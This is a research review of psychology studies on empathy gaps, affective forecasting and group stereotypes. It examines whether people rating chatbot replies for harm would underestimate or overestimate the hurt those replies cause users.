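The experiments most similar to reading insults are about social pain, the hurt of being left out or rejected. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five of these experiments, by Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald, and gives the direction of each result but not its size. All five used Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant tosses a ball with two programmed players who appear to be people. Included participants received a third of the passes, and excluded participants received a tenth.

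In the first experiment, included players, excluded players and people who hadn't played rated how bad they would feel after five unpleasant events. Excluded players expected to feel worse than the others did after the two events that involved rejection (being turned down for a date and not being invited to a party). The groups didn't differ on events that involved disappointment, anger or fear. The second experiment tested whether any bad experience would have this effect. The researchers told some included players that the game had been an intelligence test and that they had scored below average. These players rated rejection no higher than other included players did.

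In the third experiment, one participant was excluded from a game while another watched. The excluded participant then reported how much pain the game had caused, and the observer estimated it. Observers underestimated the pain when they thought they were on a different team from the excluded participant, but when they thought they were on the same team, their estimates didn't differ significantly from the participants' reports.

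In the fourth experiment, players rated their mood straight after the game and tried to recall that rating a week later. Included players remembered it accurately, but excluded players remembered feeling better than they had reported at the time.

The last experiment used middle school teachers, who played Cyberball and then read about a boy called Roger bullying a girl called Anna. Compared with the other teachers, those who had been excluded in the game thought the bullying hurt Anna more, and they wanted more support for her and harsher punishment for Roger.

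Only the third and fourth experiments can show that anyone underestimated pain, because only they compare an estimate with what the person in pain reported. Anna is fictional, so nobody knows whether the excluded teachers or the included ones judged her hurt correctly. The third experiment most resembles harm rating, because one person predicted another's reaction and the researchers checked the prediction. But it varied which team the observers thought they were on rather than how they felt. Kellogg Insight attributes the same-team observers' accuracy to their sharing the player's pain, but loyalty to a teammate could also have raised their scores.

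### Experiments on interrogation

In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) applied the same idea to the legal question of whether a method counts as torture. Many laws define torture by the severity of the pain it causes, and the officials who decide this question are rarely in pain at the time.

Participants read about sleep deprivation, solitary confinement or exposure to cold and judged how painful and how ethical the method was. Some did this while feeling a mild version of the same discomfort, by being tired, socially excluded or cold. For each method, these participants were more likely than the others to call it torture and say it should be forbidden.

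Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein point out that this difference may arise because people in discomfort overestimate the pain of the method, because people in comfort underestimate it, or both. They addressed these possibilities in a fourth experiment. Van Boven and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, take the work as evidence that people who aren't in pain underestimate it.

Like safety raters, participants in these experiments had to decide whether something was severe enough to fall into a category. Near the boundary, a small change in perceived pain is enough to reverse the decision. For example, a developer might label replies unsafe if they score 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 4. If a rater's calm lowers every score by 0.3, replies that deserve at least 2 but less than 2.3 will be labelled safe.

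### An independent test with a different result

Much of the evidence so far comes from a small group of researchers who have often worked together. Karen Auyeung and Lynn Alden tested the effect of exclusion independently of this group. Their study is a better test of accuracy because they compared every estimate with the other person's own report.

*Accurate Empathy, Social Rejection, and Social Anxiety Disorder* (2020) describes an experiment that Auyeung and Alden ran first with 134 students and then with 126 adults, half of whom had social anxiety disorder, a lasting and disabling fear of other people's judgment. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about themselves for a partner to read. The experimenter then told some participants that the partner seemed uncomfortable after reading it and didn't want to meet them, and told the rest that the partner had left because of a forgotten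 appointment. Next, participants watched four videos of people describing being excluded in high school, and rated the speakers' emotions, which the speakers had already rated themselves.

The rejection made participants feel worse but made no detectable difference to their accuracy in either sample. Adults without the disorder underestimated the speakers' negative emotions by 11 points over 20 ratings, or about half a point per rating on a five-point scale. Adults with the disorder underestimated them by about a quarter of a point.

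So ordinary people did underestimate social pain here, as we would expect from the empathy gap, but having just been rejected didn't make them more accurate. Auyeung and Alden interpret the anxious adults' smaller error as a sign that they read the speakers better. They found that anxious participants' own distress rose during the videos, and that this rise went along with higher estimates. But anxious people may simply give higher scores for negative emotion, which would also bring them closer to the truth when everyone else scores too low. Among the students, the more anxious half gave totals slightly above the speakers' own, which fits either explanation.

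This result doesn't directly contradict the Cyberball experiments. The speakers were recalling events from years before, so they may have felt much less than someone who had just been excluded, and the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The kind of rejection may also matter. Bernstein and Claypool found in *Social exclusion and pain sensitivity* that Cyberball made people more sensitive to physical pain, while "future-life" exclusion, in which people are told they will probably end up alone, made them less sensitive. They measured people's own pain, not their judgment of others, but their finding is a reason to doubt that every kind of rejection helps people appreciate someone else's hurt.

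### Applying the model to a rater at work

The participants in these experiments were students, teachers, gym visitors and other volunteers. None of them were rating AI outputs, so any conclusion about raters is an inference.

A rater working through 200 chatbot replies in a quiet room knows that some will be insulting, that they aren't addressed to her, and that she can move on after a few seconds. A reply that mocks a user's stammer may remind her that people once mocked her accent, but she doesn't feel that hurt again. If she judges the user's hurt by imagining herself in his place, her first estimate will probably be too low. Whether her final prediction is also too low depends on how much she raises that estimate to account for his stammer.

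A calm rater should underestimate hurt more for cruel replies than for mildly rude ones. Van Boven and colleagues repeated the mug experiment with chocolate bars, which people get attached to, and highlighter pens, which they mostly don't. Buyers underestimated owners' prices by $1.41 for chocolate and $0.56 for highlighters. Duan and colleagues' raters underpredicted toxicity for toxic comments, which fits this pattern, but they also overpredicted it for healthy ones. Calm can't explain the overprediction, whereas raters who were unsure and guessed near the middle of the scale could have made both errors.

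The inference also applies less to raters who aren't calm. Wang and colleagues studied comments from image raters, some of whom wrote that they were frightened. A rater who belongs to the group that a reply insults may be angry when she scores it, and might then overestimate how much other members mind.

A more serious complication is that the people who supply the group mean are usually calm study participants too. Suppose users who receive the mocking reply in a real conversation would rate their hurt at 3.5, while people with a stammer who read it in a study rate it at 2.5. A rater who predicts 2.5 has a measured bias of zero, but her prediction is one point too low for the users who actually receive the reply. Comparing her prediction with the group mean won't reveal an empathy gap that affects both. To detect it, a researcher would need reports from people soon after they had received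 such a reply.

A direct test for raters would use the Cyberball design. The researcher would randomly exclude some raters in the game and include others, then ask all of them to predict how a group would react to the same replies. The researcher would then compare both sets of predictions with the group's own ratings.

Even if the excluded raters did better, hurting raters on purpose would be a poor way to run a rating project. Briefly simulating an experience can also mislead people. Van Boven and colleagues describe research in which people who simulated blindness became more sympathetic towards blind people but also thought them less competent, because the simulation gave them a sense of suddenly losing their sight rather than of living without it.

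### When people have been through it themselves

Hiring raters who have suffered the same thing may not always help. Past suffering often increases sympathy. In one study cited in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015), adults who had had acne as teenagers felt more compassion for a teenager with acne than other adults did. But Ruttan and colleagues found that when someone was failing to cope with a hardship, people who had been through it themselves felt less compassion than people who hadn't.

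In the first study, people at a polar plunge, where participants jump into icy water, rated their compassion for a man who had lost his nerve and gone home. Those who had already plunged averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those still waiting to plunge averaged 4.60. However, the people waiting may have been kinder because they were nervous about their own turn.

Two further studies separated past experience from present feeling by including people who were still going through the ordeal. In one, students judged an employee who had given up on an exhausting 20-minute memory test. Some students had just taken the test themselves, some had taken it a week earlier, and some had not taken it. In the other, people with different histories of unemployment read about a jobless man who had started selling drugs.

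| Average rating | Going through it now | Never went through it | Went through it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the employee who gave up (0–100) | 54.3 | 47.4 | 41.9 |
| Compassion for the jobless man (1–7) | 5.15 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Difficulty of overcoming unemployment (1–7) | 5.48 | 5.01 | 4.60 |

On every measure, people who had come through the ordeal were the harshest and people still in it were the most generous. The differences were moderate (standardised effects of about 0.3 to 0.5). The memory test is the stronger evidence because Ruttan and colleagues assigned students to the three conditions at random, while people who have found work again may differ in many ways from people still looking.

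Ruttan and colleagues argue that a hardship seems easier to bear in hindsight because people who have overcome it can't bring back the distress and know that they managed. They can remember that a divorce was the worst time of their lives without feeling that distress again. Someone still going through a divorce feels the distress and doesn't yet know that they will manage. This would explain why students who had just taken the memory test judged the employee so differently from those who had taken it a week earlier.

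The effect depended on how the other person was coping. In a study of 323 people, those who had been bullied felt less compassion than others did for a bullied student who lashed out and injured people (4.89 against 5.43). They viewed the student more favourably than others did when he put up with the bullying. When he lashed out because of a sibling's death, their own history of being bullied made no difference. In another study, 99 of 112 participants expected a teacher who had overcome bullying to be more lenient towards the violent student than a teacher with no experience of it.

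Sympathy and blame differ from predicted hurt, so these results don't show that raters with painful histories underpredict harm. The ratings of how hard unemployment is to overcome are closer to a prediction, and they were lower among raters with past experience of it. The risk of underprediction seems greatest when a rater can see the other person's response, for example in a chat log where a user answers an insult with threats. A rater who once ignored the same insult may decide that the user is overreacting and that the insult was therefore mild.

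Two other studies suggest that experience may give people more confidence than accuracy. In research that Van Boven and colleagues cite, new mothers felt more concern for other new mothers than pregnant women without children did, and thought they understood them better, but were no better at identifying what those mothers were thinking. *Hot Pain, Cold Empathy* (2026) reports interviews in which 44 people ranked the severity of different kinds of suffering and consistently placed the kind they had experienced lower. The ranking alone can't show that they underestimated it, because they may instead have overestimated the suffering they hadn't experienced.

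Even when people get prompt feedback, what they learn may not carry over to a new situation. Van Boven and colleagues had participants make offers for other people's possessions, and the offers rose over four rounds as participants learned how much owners wanted. When the researchers switched to a different object, the offers dropped back to where they had started. A rater who has learned that one kind of insult hurts more than she thought may have to learn the same thing about another kind.

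### Whether repeated exposure dulls judgment

Raters also become familiar with harmful content through their work. In *Too much experience*, Campbell, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied how such familiarity affects predictions about people seeing something for the first time. They asked participants to copy out the same joke once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny and, Duke Today (2014) reports, thought others would too. Van Boven and colleagues describe similar results for shocking pictures of Lady Gaga, motorcycle stunts and the noise of vacuum cleaners. People whose reactions had faded didn't allow for how strong those reactions had been at first.

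If repetition also dulls reactions to insults, a rater's predictions of harm will drift downwards over a long assignment even though the replies get no milder. But the experiments repeated identical material, while a rater sees a new reply each time, and a new insult may restore some of the original reaction. The joke also had no victim. People who hear the same slur throughout their lives may react less over time, or each new instance may hurt more because of the earlier ones. A rater who has grown numb to the slur could react more like people whose hurt has faded than a new rater would, and less like people whose hurt has grown.

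Exposure could also improve judgment. Campbell and colleagues note that some personal experience often makes people better at predicting others' feelings, but too much can make them worse. A rater who has seen many coded insults may recognise one that a newcomer would miss, but underestimate how much it hurts.

A developer can check for both effects by giving half of the raters a set of replies at the start of the assignment and the other half the same replies at the end. If the late predictions average further below the group mean than the early ones, exposure has made the raters underestimate the hurt more. If the late predictions also correlate better with the group's ratings across the set, the raters have become better at telling which replies hurt most, and the developer could keep their ranking but raise their scores.

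## Why raters may overestimate another person's hurt

People usually overestimate how strongly an event will make them feel. Psychologists have found this by comparing people's predictions, called affective forecasts, with the feelings they report afterwards. The impact bias is the tendency to expect feelings to be stronger or last longer than they do. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy their holidays. In *The Zoom solution*, participants found online conversations with people who disagreed with them much less stressful than they had predicted (a standardised difference of 1.11).

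*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) describes overestimation as the predominant finding, but it also cites studies in which people predicted feelings accurately or underestimated them. For example, people underestimated the pain of social exclusion.

Raters who forecast other people's feelings the way they forecast their own would often predict too much hurt. Researchers can test this only by asking those other people how they felt, and several of the studies that seem most relevant didn't include this step.

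### Where the impact bias comes from

Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, names two main causes. One is focalism, concentrating on the central event and overlooking everything else that will affect the person's mood. A rater who reads the chatbot's line about the Korean American accountant may picture her reading it, but not the rest of her morning, such as meeting twenty colleagues or dealing with a laptop that won't start. Rating forms probably encourage this, because raters see the reply by itself and answer questions only about harm.

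The other cause is immune neglect, the failure to allow for how well people cope. By the evening the accountant may have told the story to a friend as a joke, or decided the chatbot is too stupid to be worth minding.

Barkan describes doctors who may have overestimated their patients' suffering. A drug company's representative told her that kidney cancer patients preferred 30 days of continuous treatment to three ten-day courses with two-month rests between them. The doctors refused to switch because they thought it inhumane to make patients suffer without a break. The representative was promoting the 30-day drug, so the story is weak evidence, but it shows how kindness can lead someone to misjudge another person's suffering.

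Some of the apparent bias may come from how researchers word the question. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people can predict how strongly they will feel about an event, and that they seem to overestimate partly because researchers ask how they will feel in general. Suppose a researcher asks a rater how bad the accountant will feel the next day, on a scale from 0 to 4. The rater thinks about how she will feel about the remark and answers 3. The next day the accountant reports 1 because she is having a good day, although she would still rate her feelings about the remark as 3. The rater seems to have overestimated by 2 points, but he predicted her feelings about the remark correctly.

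Whether people seem to overestimate a feeling also depends on when researchers measure it. Moeck and colleagues had 209 people in Australia forecast each evening how they would feel the next day. Forecasts of negative feeling averaged 29.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants' ratings averaged the same when they looked back at the end of the day, but the ratings they gave at random moments during the day averaged 23.7, about 6 points lower than the forecasts.

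### Predictions checked against the other person's report

Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Empathic forecasting*, compared people's predictions of someone else's feelings with what that person later felt. In three studies, people overestimated how much an emotional event would affect the other person, for friends as well as strangers, and even when they had other information. In one case, they overestimated how upset someone else would be about failing a test.

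Pollmann and Finkenauer also found that people's predictions of someone else's feelings matched that person's own forecast better than what the person later felt. If a researcher asks Asian Americans how they would feel if a chatbot introduced them with a stereotype, their answers are also forecasts. The group mean from a hypothetical question like this can hide an overestimate that raters share, just as a mean from calm study participants can hide a shared underestimate.

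*Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest body of evidence. Participants learned about a real person's experience and rated that person's emotions. The table shows the average difference, in scale points, between their ratings and the person's own, with positive numbers for overestimation.

| How participants learned about the experience | Negative emotions | Positive emotions |
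|---|---|---|
| Read short texts (201 people in the US) | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Watched videos (1,219 people in Israel) | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Heard a stranger tell the story live (115 pairs) | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Recalled a live conversation one to three days later | 1.13 | 0.43 |

Participants overestimated negative emotions every time, and overestimated positive ones less or not at all. Couples who had just had their first child also slightly overestimated each other's negative emotions. People seem unaware of this tendency. In a UK survey of 403 people, respondents believed that others underestimated the strength of their feelings.

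Genzer and colleagues considered whether listeners use higher numbers than storytellers for the same feeling. In another experiment, they had listeners rate their own emotions after hearing a stranger's story, and these ratings were about the same as the storytellers' self-ratings. They concluded that the bias is specific to judging other people. But someone who hears about a bad experience would probably feel less than the person who had it. If listeners felt less but gave the same scores, they were using higher numbers for the same feeling, which could account for some of the overestimation.

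The storytellers may also have understated their feelings. Genzer and colleagues treat self-reports as the truth, and argue that misreporting shouldn't produce the same error everywhere, because people play their emotions down in some situations and up in others.

These results conflict with Auyeung and Alden's finding that adults without social anxiety disorder underestimated the negative emotions of people in videos. Auyeung and Alden used four videos, while Genzer and colleagues used 155 videos of 25 people. If a few speakers in the smaller set showed little of the strong emotion they felt, nearly every viewer would have underestimated it. All the speakers in that set also described being excluded, and people may underestimate that kind of hurt. The larger set is better evidence about personal stories in general, though the hurt described in the smaller set is closer to what an insult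 causes.

### When overestimating is the safer mistake

Genzer and colleagues explain the bias with error management theory, according to which people lean towards the less harmful mistake when they are unsure. For example, treating a baby's cry as more urgent than it is wastes a little effort, whereas ignoring a real emergency could be fatal.

The same reasoning can make a rater overpredict even when his beliefs are accurate. Suppose he thinks that a group's average hurt is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. To be right on average, he should answer 2. But suppose he considers each point of missed harm three times as bad as each point of exaggerated harm. Answering 2 then has an expected cost of

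(1 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1.33

because he is one point too high if the truth is 1 and one point too low if it is 3. Answering 3 has an expected cost of

(2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1

so he answers 3, and overpredicts by a point on average. He hasn't misjudged the group. He has chosen the number that best protects it, and a rater working on a safety project has an obvious reason to do so.

This would also explain why the bias is smaller between partners, who have less need to allow for uncertainty about each other's feelings. The comparison is inexact, though, because the couples rated each other's ordinary days while the strangers rated emotional stories.

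### Imagining a racist remark and hearing one

*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment on how people expect to react to racism, published that year by the psychologist Kerry Kawakami and three colleagues. The researchers recruited 120 volunteers, none of them Black. Some waited in a room with two actors, one Black and one white, who posed as fellow participants. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out of the room. The white actor then said nothing, said "Typical, I hate it when black people do that," or used a racial slur. When the Black actor came back, the volunteer reported their mood and chose one of the two actors as a partner for a word task.

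Other volunteers read a description of these events, or watched a video filmed from the point of view of a volunteer in the room, and predicted how they would feel and whom they would choose. They expected either remark to upset them badly, but the people who heard a remark in person reported no more distress than those who heard none.

Predictions about the choice of partner were also wrong, though accounts of the experiment give different figures. Yong reports that between 10% and 20% of readers and 17% of video watchers said they would choose the white actor, while 63% and 73% of the people in the room did. Subrahmanyan, in the *Yale Daily News*, gives 25% for readers, 17% for video watchers and 71% for people in the room. York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* gives 63% for people in the room. The predictions were at least 38 percentage points too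 low, whichever figures are used.

The gap between predicted and reported distress is better supported than the finding that the remarks caused no distress. If half of the 120 volunteers were in the room, only about 20 people witnessed each of the three versions, which is enough to detect a large difference in distress but not a moderate one.

Researchers have explained this gap in several ways:

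- Elizabeth Dunn, one of Kawakami's co-authors, suggests that people who hear a slur may reduce their discomfort by treating it as a joke or a harmless remark.
- John Dovidio, another co-author, suggests that surprise may have led them to discount it, or that unconscious bias made it seem less wrong.
- Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie, who wrote a commentary on the experiment, suggest that the predictors thought of themselves as egalitarians, while the people in the room thought of themselves as cooperative research participants with a task to do.

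If Smith and Mackie are right, the predictors may have known how much racism upsets them in ordinary life but failed to imagine how taking part in a study would change their reaction.

The volunteers were non-Black bystanders, so the experiment is relevant to a rater predicting how upset a non-Black bystander would be. The remark was about a Black actor, who had left the room before the white actor made it, and nobody measured his feelings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Black people are less hurt by racist remarks than others expect, and it gives no average reaction for a rater predicting how Black readers would react.

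Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, studied the targets of harassment. They asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable and whether women should wear bras to work. They then put 50 other women through what seemed to be a real interview, in which the interviewer asked some of them the same three questions.

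Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Most (62%) said they would ask the interviewer why he had asked the question or tell him it was inappropriate, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question. The women who were actually harassed reported fear, and they didn't behave as the others had imagined.

The women who imagined the interview expected too much anger and too little fear. A rater could make the same mistake, and a single question about how "upset" a target would be could hide both errors. We can't calculate the size of either error here, because the women who imagined the interview described their reactions, while the interviewed women rated their moods on a five-point scale.

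In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) review research on both targets and bystanders and conclude that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. This suggests that members of a targeted group may also overestimate their own reactions. But these are errors about one's own future feelings, and an outsider could still predict less hurt than the targets report.

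### The third-person effect

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for the belief that media content affects other people more than oneself. A rater who says a hateful post doesn't bother him but would upset most readers may be showing this effect.

Researchers usually measure overestimation of others' hurt by subtracting people's answers about themselves from their answers about others. Whether the difference reveals a mistake depends on who the others are. Suppose everyone in a town rates how much a post upsets them and predicts the town's average rating. The ratings average 1, but the predictions average 2. Both numbers describe the same people, so they can't both be right. Either the residents overestimated each other's distress or they understated their own. If they had predicted the reaction of the group that the post attacks, both numbers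 could be right. The same caution applies to the gap between DIVE raters' scores for themselves and for others.

Igou (2008), in *"How Long Will I Suffer?" Versus "How Long Will You Suffer?"*, found that people expect others to suffer longer than they would themselves. In one example, people thought that they and another person would be equally upset at failing a driving test, but that they themselves would be coping much better four days later. Igou traced the difference to how much people know about coping, since they know what cheers them up but not what would cheer up a stranger.

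*Forecasting the duration of emotions* (2019) attributes the difference to wishful thinking. In its six studies, people predicted that their own positive emotions would outlast their negative ones, but they were less optimistic about other people's emotions. If wishful thinking is the reason, the predictions for others may be more realistic. Both explanations could be true even if people didn't overestimate others' suffering, and only comparing the predictions with those other people's own reports could show whether they did.

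In *I and My Friends are Good People*, Hess, Cossette and Hareli (2016) found a similar difference for rude behaviour. Participants imagined either committing or suffering a small rudeness, such as cutting off another car at a motorway exit. On a scale of negative emotion from 0 to 6, imagined victims expected to feel 1.83, while imagined offenders expected the victim to feel 2.38. When the rudeness was towards a friend, such as backing out of dinner at the last minute, the figures were 2.59 and 3.18. Hess and colleagues argue that people like to see themselves as able to rise above such things, which would mean that participants underestimated their own hurt rather than overestimating the other person's.

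People who imagine being the offender may also expect more hurt because they feel responsible for it. In *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher asked people to predict how a pleasant or an unpleasant video would affect another participant. People predicted a stronger reaction when they would choose the video themselves than when a computer would choose it at random. Raters who think their label will decide whether thousands of people see a reply may predict more hurt for the same reason, although nobody seems to have tested this.

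Barkan's experiment compared predictions with real reactions only for the participants who decided for themselves. She divided 120 students into three groups. One group decided for themselves whether to repeat a gamble, once while imagining that they had won the first round and again after winning it. They expected to accept the second gamble 63% of the time and accepted it 56% of the time. A second group made both decisions on behalf of "a regular student", and their answers fell from 68% to 47%. Both figures were guesses about an imaginary student, so this larger drop shows only that the participants changed their minds, not that impact bias is larger for other people. The third group answered for a close friend, and their answers rose from 42% to 62%.

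*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) analyzed answers from 198 students in Germany about the effects of warnings before disturbing course material, both on themselves and on others.

| Expected effect of a warning | On themselves | On others | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the material | 48% | 71% | 0.26 |
| Distress before seeing the material | 60% | 73% | 0.37 |
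| A weaker negative reaction to the material | 31% | 42% | 0.09 |
| A stronger negative reaction to the material | 37% | 43% | (same question) |

The differences for avoidance and for distress beforehand were statistically significant, but the difference for the reaction to the material wasn't. Students disagreed about whether warnings make the reaction weaker or stronger, so their answers cancelled out to an average of no change. Even so, more students expected an effect on others than on themselves. Only 14% thought that warnings would have no effect on how others reacted, compared with 31% who thought so about themselves.

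The survey recorded only students' beliefs, but Sevincer and colleagues compared them with a meta-analysis of 12 experiments. In those experiments, warnings didn't make people avoid the material or change how badly they reacted to it. The students were therefore wrong to expect avoidance, and their answers about others were further from the evidence than their answers about themselves. Warnings did increase distress before people saw the material, as most students expected. We can't tell whether the students overestimated this distress, because they rated how far they agreed that warnings cause distress, not how much distress warnings cause. They also weren't asked to predict how much the material itself would hurt anyone, as a harm rater must.

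### How both errors can occur

The hot-cold empathy gap and the impact bias can affect the same rater's predictions about the same reply. The gap concerns how strong a feeling is while it lasts, and the impact bias often concerns how long it lasts. The accountant's reaction might look like this:

| | Rater's prediction | What she feels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| While reading the line | 2 | 3 | −1 |
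| The next day | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

The rater has never felt the sting of this particular remark, so he underestimates how much it hurts her at first. He also doesn't think about her evening with friends, so he expects the hurt to fade more slowly than it does. Suppose a researcher asks him how hurt she would be, without saying when, and he answers 2. If she would rate her hurt at 3 at first and 0.5 later, he will appear to underpredict by 1 or overpredict by 1.5, depending on when the researcher asks her.

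Timing helps explain why the experiments disagree. In the Cyberball experiment described earlier, excluded players reported their pain straight after the game, and observers who thought they were on another team underestimated it. Genzer and colleagues' storytellers described past events they had had time to come to terms with, while their listeners were hearing about them for the first time. But Auyeung and Alden's speakers also described old events, and viewers still underestimated their pain, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

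In Genzer and colleagues' study, listeners who felt stronger emotions during the conversation overestimated the storyteller's emotions more when they recalled the conversation days later. They may have projected their own feelings onto the storyteller. If raters do the same, one who is shaken by an image would overestimate the hurt it causes, and one who is bored by it would underestimate it. The finding could also arise because some listeners give high scores to everything, including their own feelings.

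Calm people can overestimate one emotion because they underestimate another. In the dancing experiment, people who only imagined the choice underestimated how much embarrassment would deter them. The women who imagined the harassing interview may have underestimated their fear, and so expected to be angry and to object. Some of the people making predictions in Kawakami's study may have overlooked how awkward it would be to reject the white actor, and overestimated how firmly they would act on their disapproval. If so, the empathy gap helped produce what looks like an impact bias.

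Underprediction therefore seems most likely when a rater is calm, the hurt is sharp and social, and the person reports it immediately. Overprediction seems most likely when the event is mild or long past, the rater knows little about how the person copes, and the question makes the rater think only about the harm. Duan and colleagues found errors in both directions, which fits this account but also fits guessing near the middle of the scale. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could ask people who actually received such replies how they felt right away and again a day later, and have raters predict both answers. Raters who were merely guessing near the middle would give similar predictions for both times and for every reply. Raters with both biases would rank the replies correctly but predict too little hurt for the first report and too much for the second.

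## How beliefs about a group change the harm predicted for its members

A rater may predict that two people will react differently to the same reply because he has different beliefs about their groups. In the two-step model, he imagines his own reaction and then adjusts for how he thinks the group differs from him, and stereotypes affect this adjustment.

Some stereotypes are about particular emotions. Many Americans associate anger more with Black people than with white people, and more with men than with women. They expect a Black man to be angrier than a white man about the same bad news, but not sadder or more afraid. They expect no difference in anger about good news. The stereotype therefore changes predictions about events that could make anyone angry, such as an insult from a chatbot.

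Other stereotypes are about toughness. A rater who thinks Black people are quick to anger and hard to hurt could predict too much anger and too little pain from the same reply. As with the imagined job interview, asking only how "upset" someone would be could hide both errors.

### What a gap between two predictions can show

Experiments on these beliefs often compare predictions about two groups without measuring how either group reacts. Suppose users tell a chatbot that their heating has failed, and it tells them to stop whining and put on a coat. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters might predict an average hurt of 1.6 for poor users and 2.5 for wealthy users. Both predictions could be accurate, or one or both could be too high or too low.

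| Real average, poor users | Real average, wealthy users | Error for poor users | Error for wealthy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the predictions is 0.9 in every row. If we know the two groups react equally, the gap shows that raters treated them unequally, but we can't tell which prediction is wrong. If the groups react differently, the gap may be accurate.

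### The belief that hardship toughens people

Cheek and Shafir (2020), in *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, report 18 studies of the belief that poor people are less affected by bad events. In most of them, participants read about someone called Jordan, whose family either struggled to pay for food and rent or never had to worry about money. They then rated from 0 to 10 how badly various events would affect Jordan, from getting an overcooked takeaway to being mocked by a boss.

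| Who made the predictions | Poor Jordan | Well-off Jordan | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 6.03 | 7.90 | 1.09 |
| Online participants, with Jordan aged five (409 people) | 5.70 | 7.79 | 1.19 |
| Social workers and social work students (89) | 6.27 | 7.64 | 0.93 |
| Trainee therapists (37) | 4.97 | 6.99 | 1.39 |
| Teachers across the US, with Jordan aged ten (156) | 6.47 | 7.26 | 0.45 |
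| Nationally representative US sample (772) | 5.94 | 6.90 | 0.49 |

The national sample is probably the best guide to the size of the effect among Americans, and it showed a difference about half as large as the online samples did. The table's figures for that sample are for events that other participants had judged equally unexpected for rich and poor people, such as nearly being hit by a speeding car. The gap therefore isn't just due to a belief that poor people expect bad events more than rich people do.

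Some of the 336 participants in the study in the first row learned nothing about Jordan's finances. Their average prediction was 6.97, almost exactly halfway between the other two averages, so learning that Jordan was poor lowered the prediction by about as much as learning that Jordan was well off raised it.

Participants expected pleasant events to affect poor Jordan more than well-off Jordan (8.16 versus 7.41), so they did not think that poor people feel less in general.

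Cheek and Shafir argue that the belief is often false. They cite research in which lasting hardship makes people more vulnerable to later stress, although overcoming mild adversity can sometimes make them more resilient. They also point out that a rich person whose heating fails can check into a hotel. When participants rated how the events would affect themselves, the poorer ones expected to be hurt at least as much as the richer ones. The gap is therefore unlikely to be accurate, but these ratings are forecasts too, so they can't show whether participants predicted too little hurt for poor people, too much for rich people or both.

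*People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty* reports four studies, with 3,052 participants in total, in which people expected harassment and abuse to do less harm to poor women than to affluent women.

### Race and predictions of social pain

In *Race-Based Biases in Judgments of Social Pain* (Deska, Kunstman and colleagues, 2020), participants saw photographs of Black and white strangers and rated from 1 to 4 how painful each person would find ten events, such as a friend making fun of them in front of others. Participants predicted less pain for Black people than for white people in each of seven samples, which ranged from 118 to 276 people. The gaps were small, from 0.09 to 0.17 points.

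In one of these studies, Deska and colleagues recruited Black and white participants and first asked them how much pain they themselves would feel.

| Average predicted pain | For themselves | For white strangers | For Black strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants (150) | 2.72 | 2.68 | 2.54 |
| Black participants (126) | 2.73 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Black and white participants expected almost the same pain for themselves, yet both groups predicted less pain for Black strangers than for white strangers. If participants' forecasts for themselves were accurate on average, both groups underpredicted Black people's pain by about 0.2 points and were nearly right about white people's. But if everyone overestimated their own pain by 0.2 points, the predictions for Black people were right and those for white people were too high. In either case, participants predicted a difference between Black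 and white people that didn't appear in the two groups' forecasts for themselves.

Black participants showed the gap too, so asking raters to predict how their own group would react wouldn't necessarily remove it. Asking raters how they themselves would react might remove it, since Black participants didn't expect less pain for themselves.

Deska and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that Black people have harder lives and that hardship toughens them. Their test of this explanation was weak. They used four questions to measure perceived hardship, but the answers didn't form a single scale. When they analysed the questions in pairs, the pair about privilege and luck helped explain the gap, but the pair about adversity didn't reliably do so.

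Cheek and Shafir's experiments are better evidence that hardship matters, because they varied Jordan's finances at random. In their national sample, participants expected the equally unexpected events to affect a poor Black person and a poor white person equally. They expected a well-off Black person to be less affected than a well-off white person, and a further study suggested that participants assumed the Black person was less wealthy despite reading the same description. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that Black and white Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less physical pain. It also attributed this belief to perceived status rather than to race itself. A rater who knows only that a user is Black may therefore assume that the user has had a hard life and is tougher as a result.

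Deska and colleagues used ten events in their studies, none of which was about race. They left out discrimination on purpose, because participants who know that Black people face more of it might judge it differently. The results apply most directly when a chatbot is rude to a Black user without mentioning race. A rater judging a racial slur might expect it to hurt more because of a history of discrimination.

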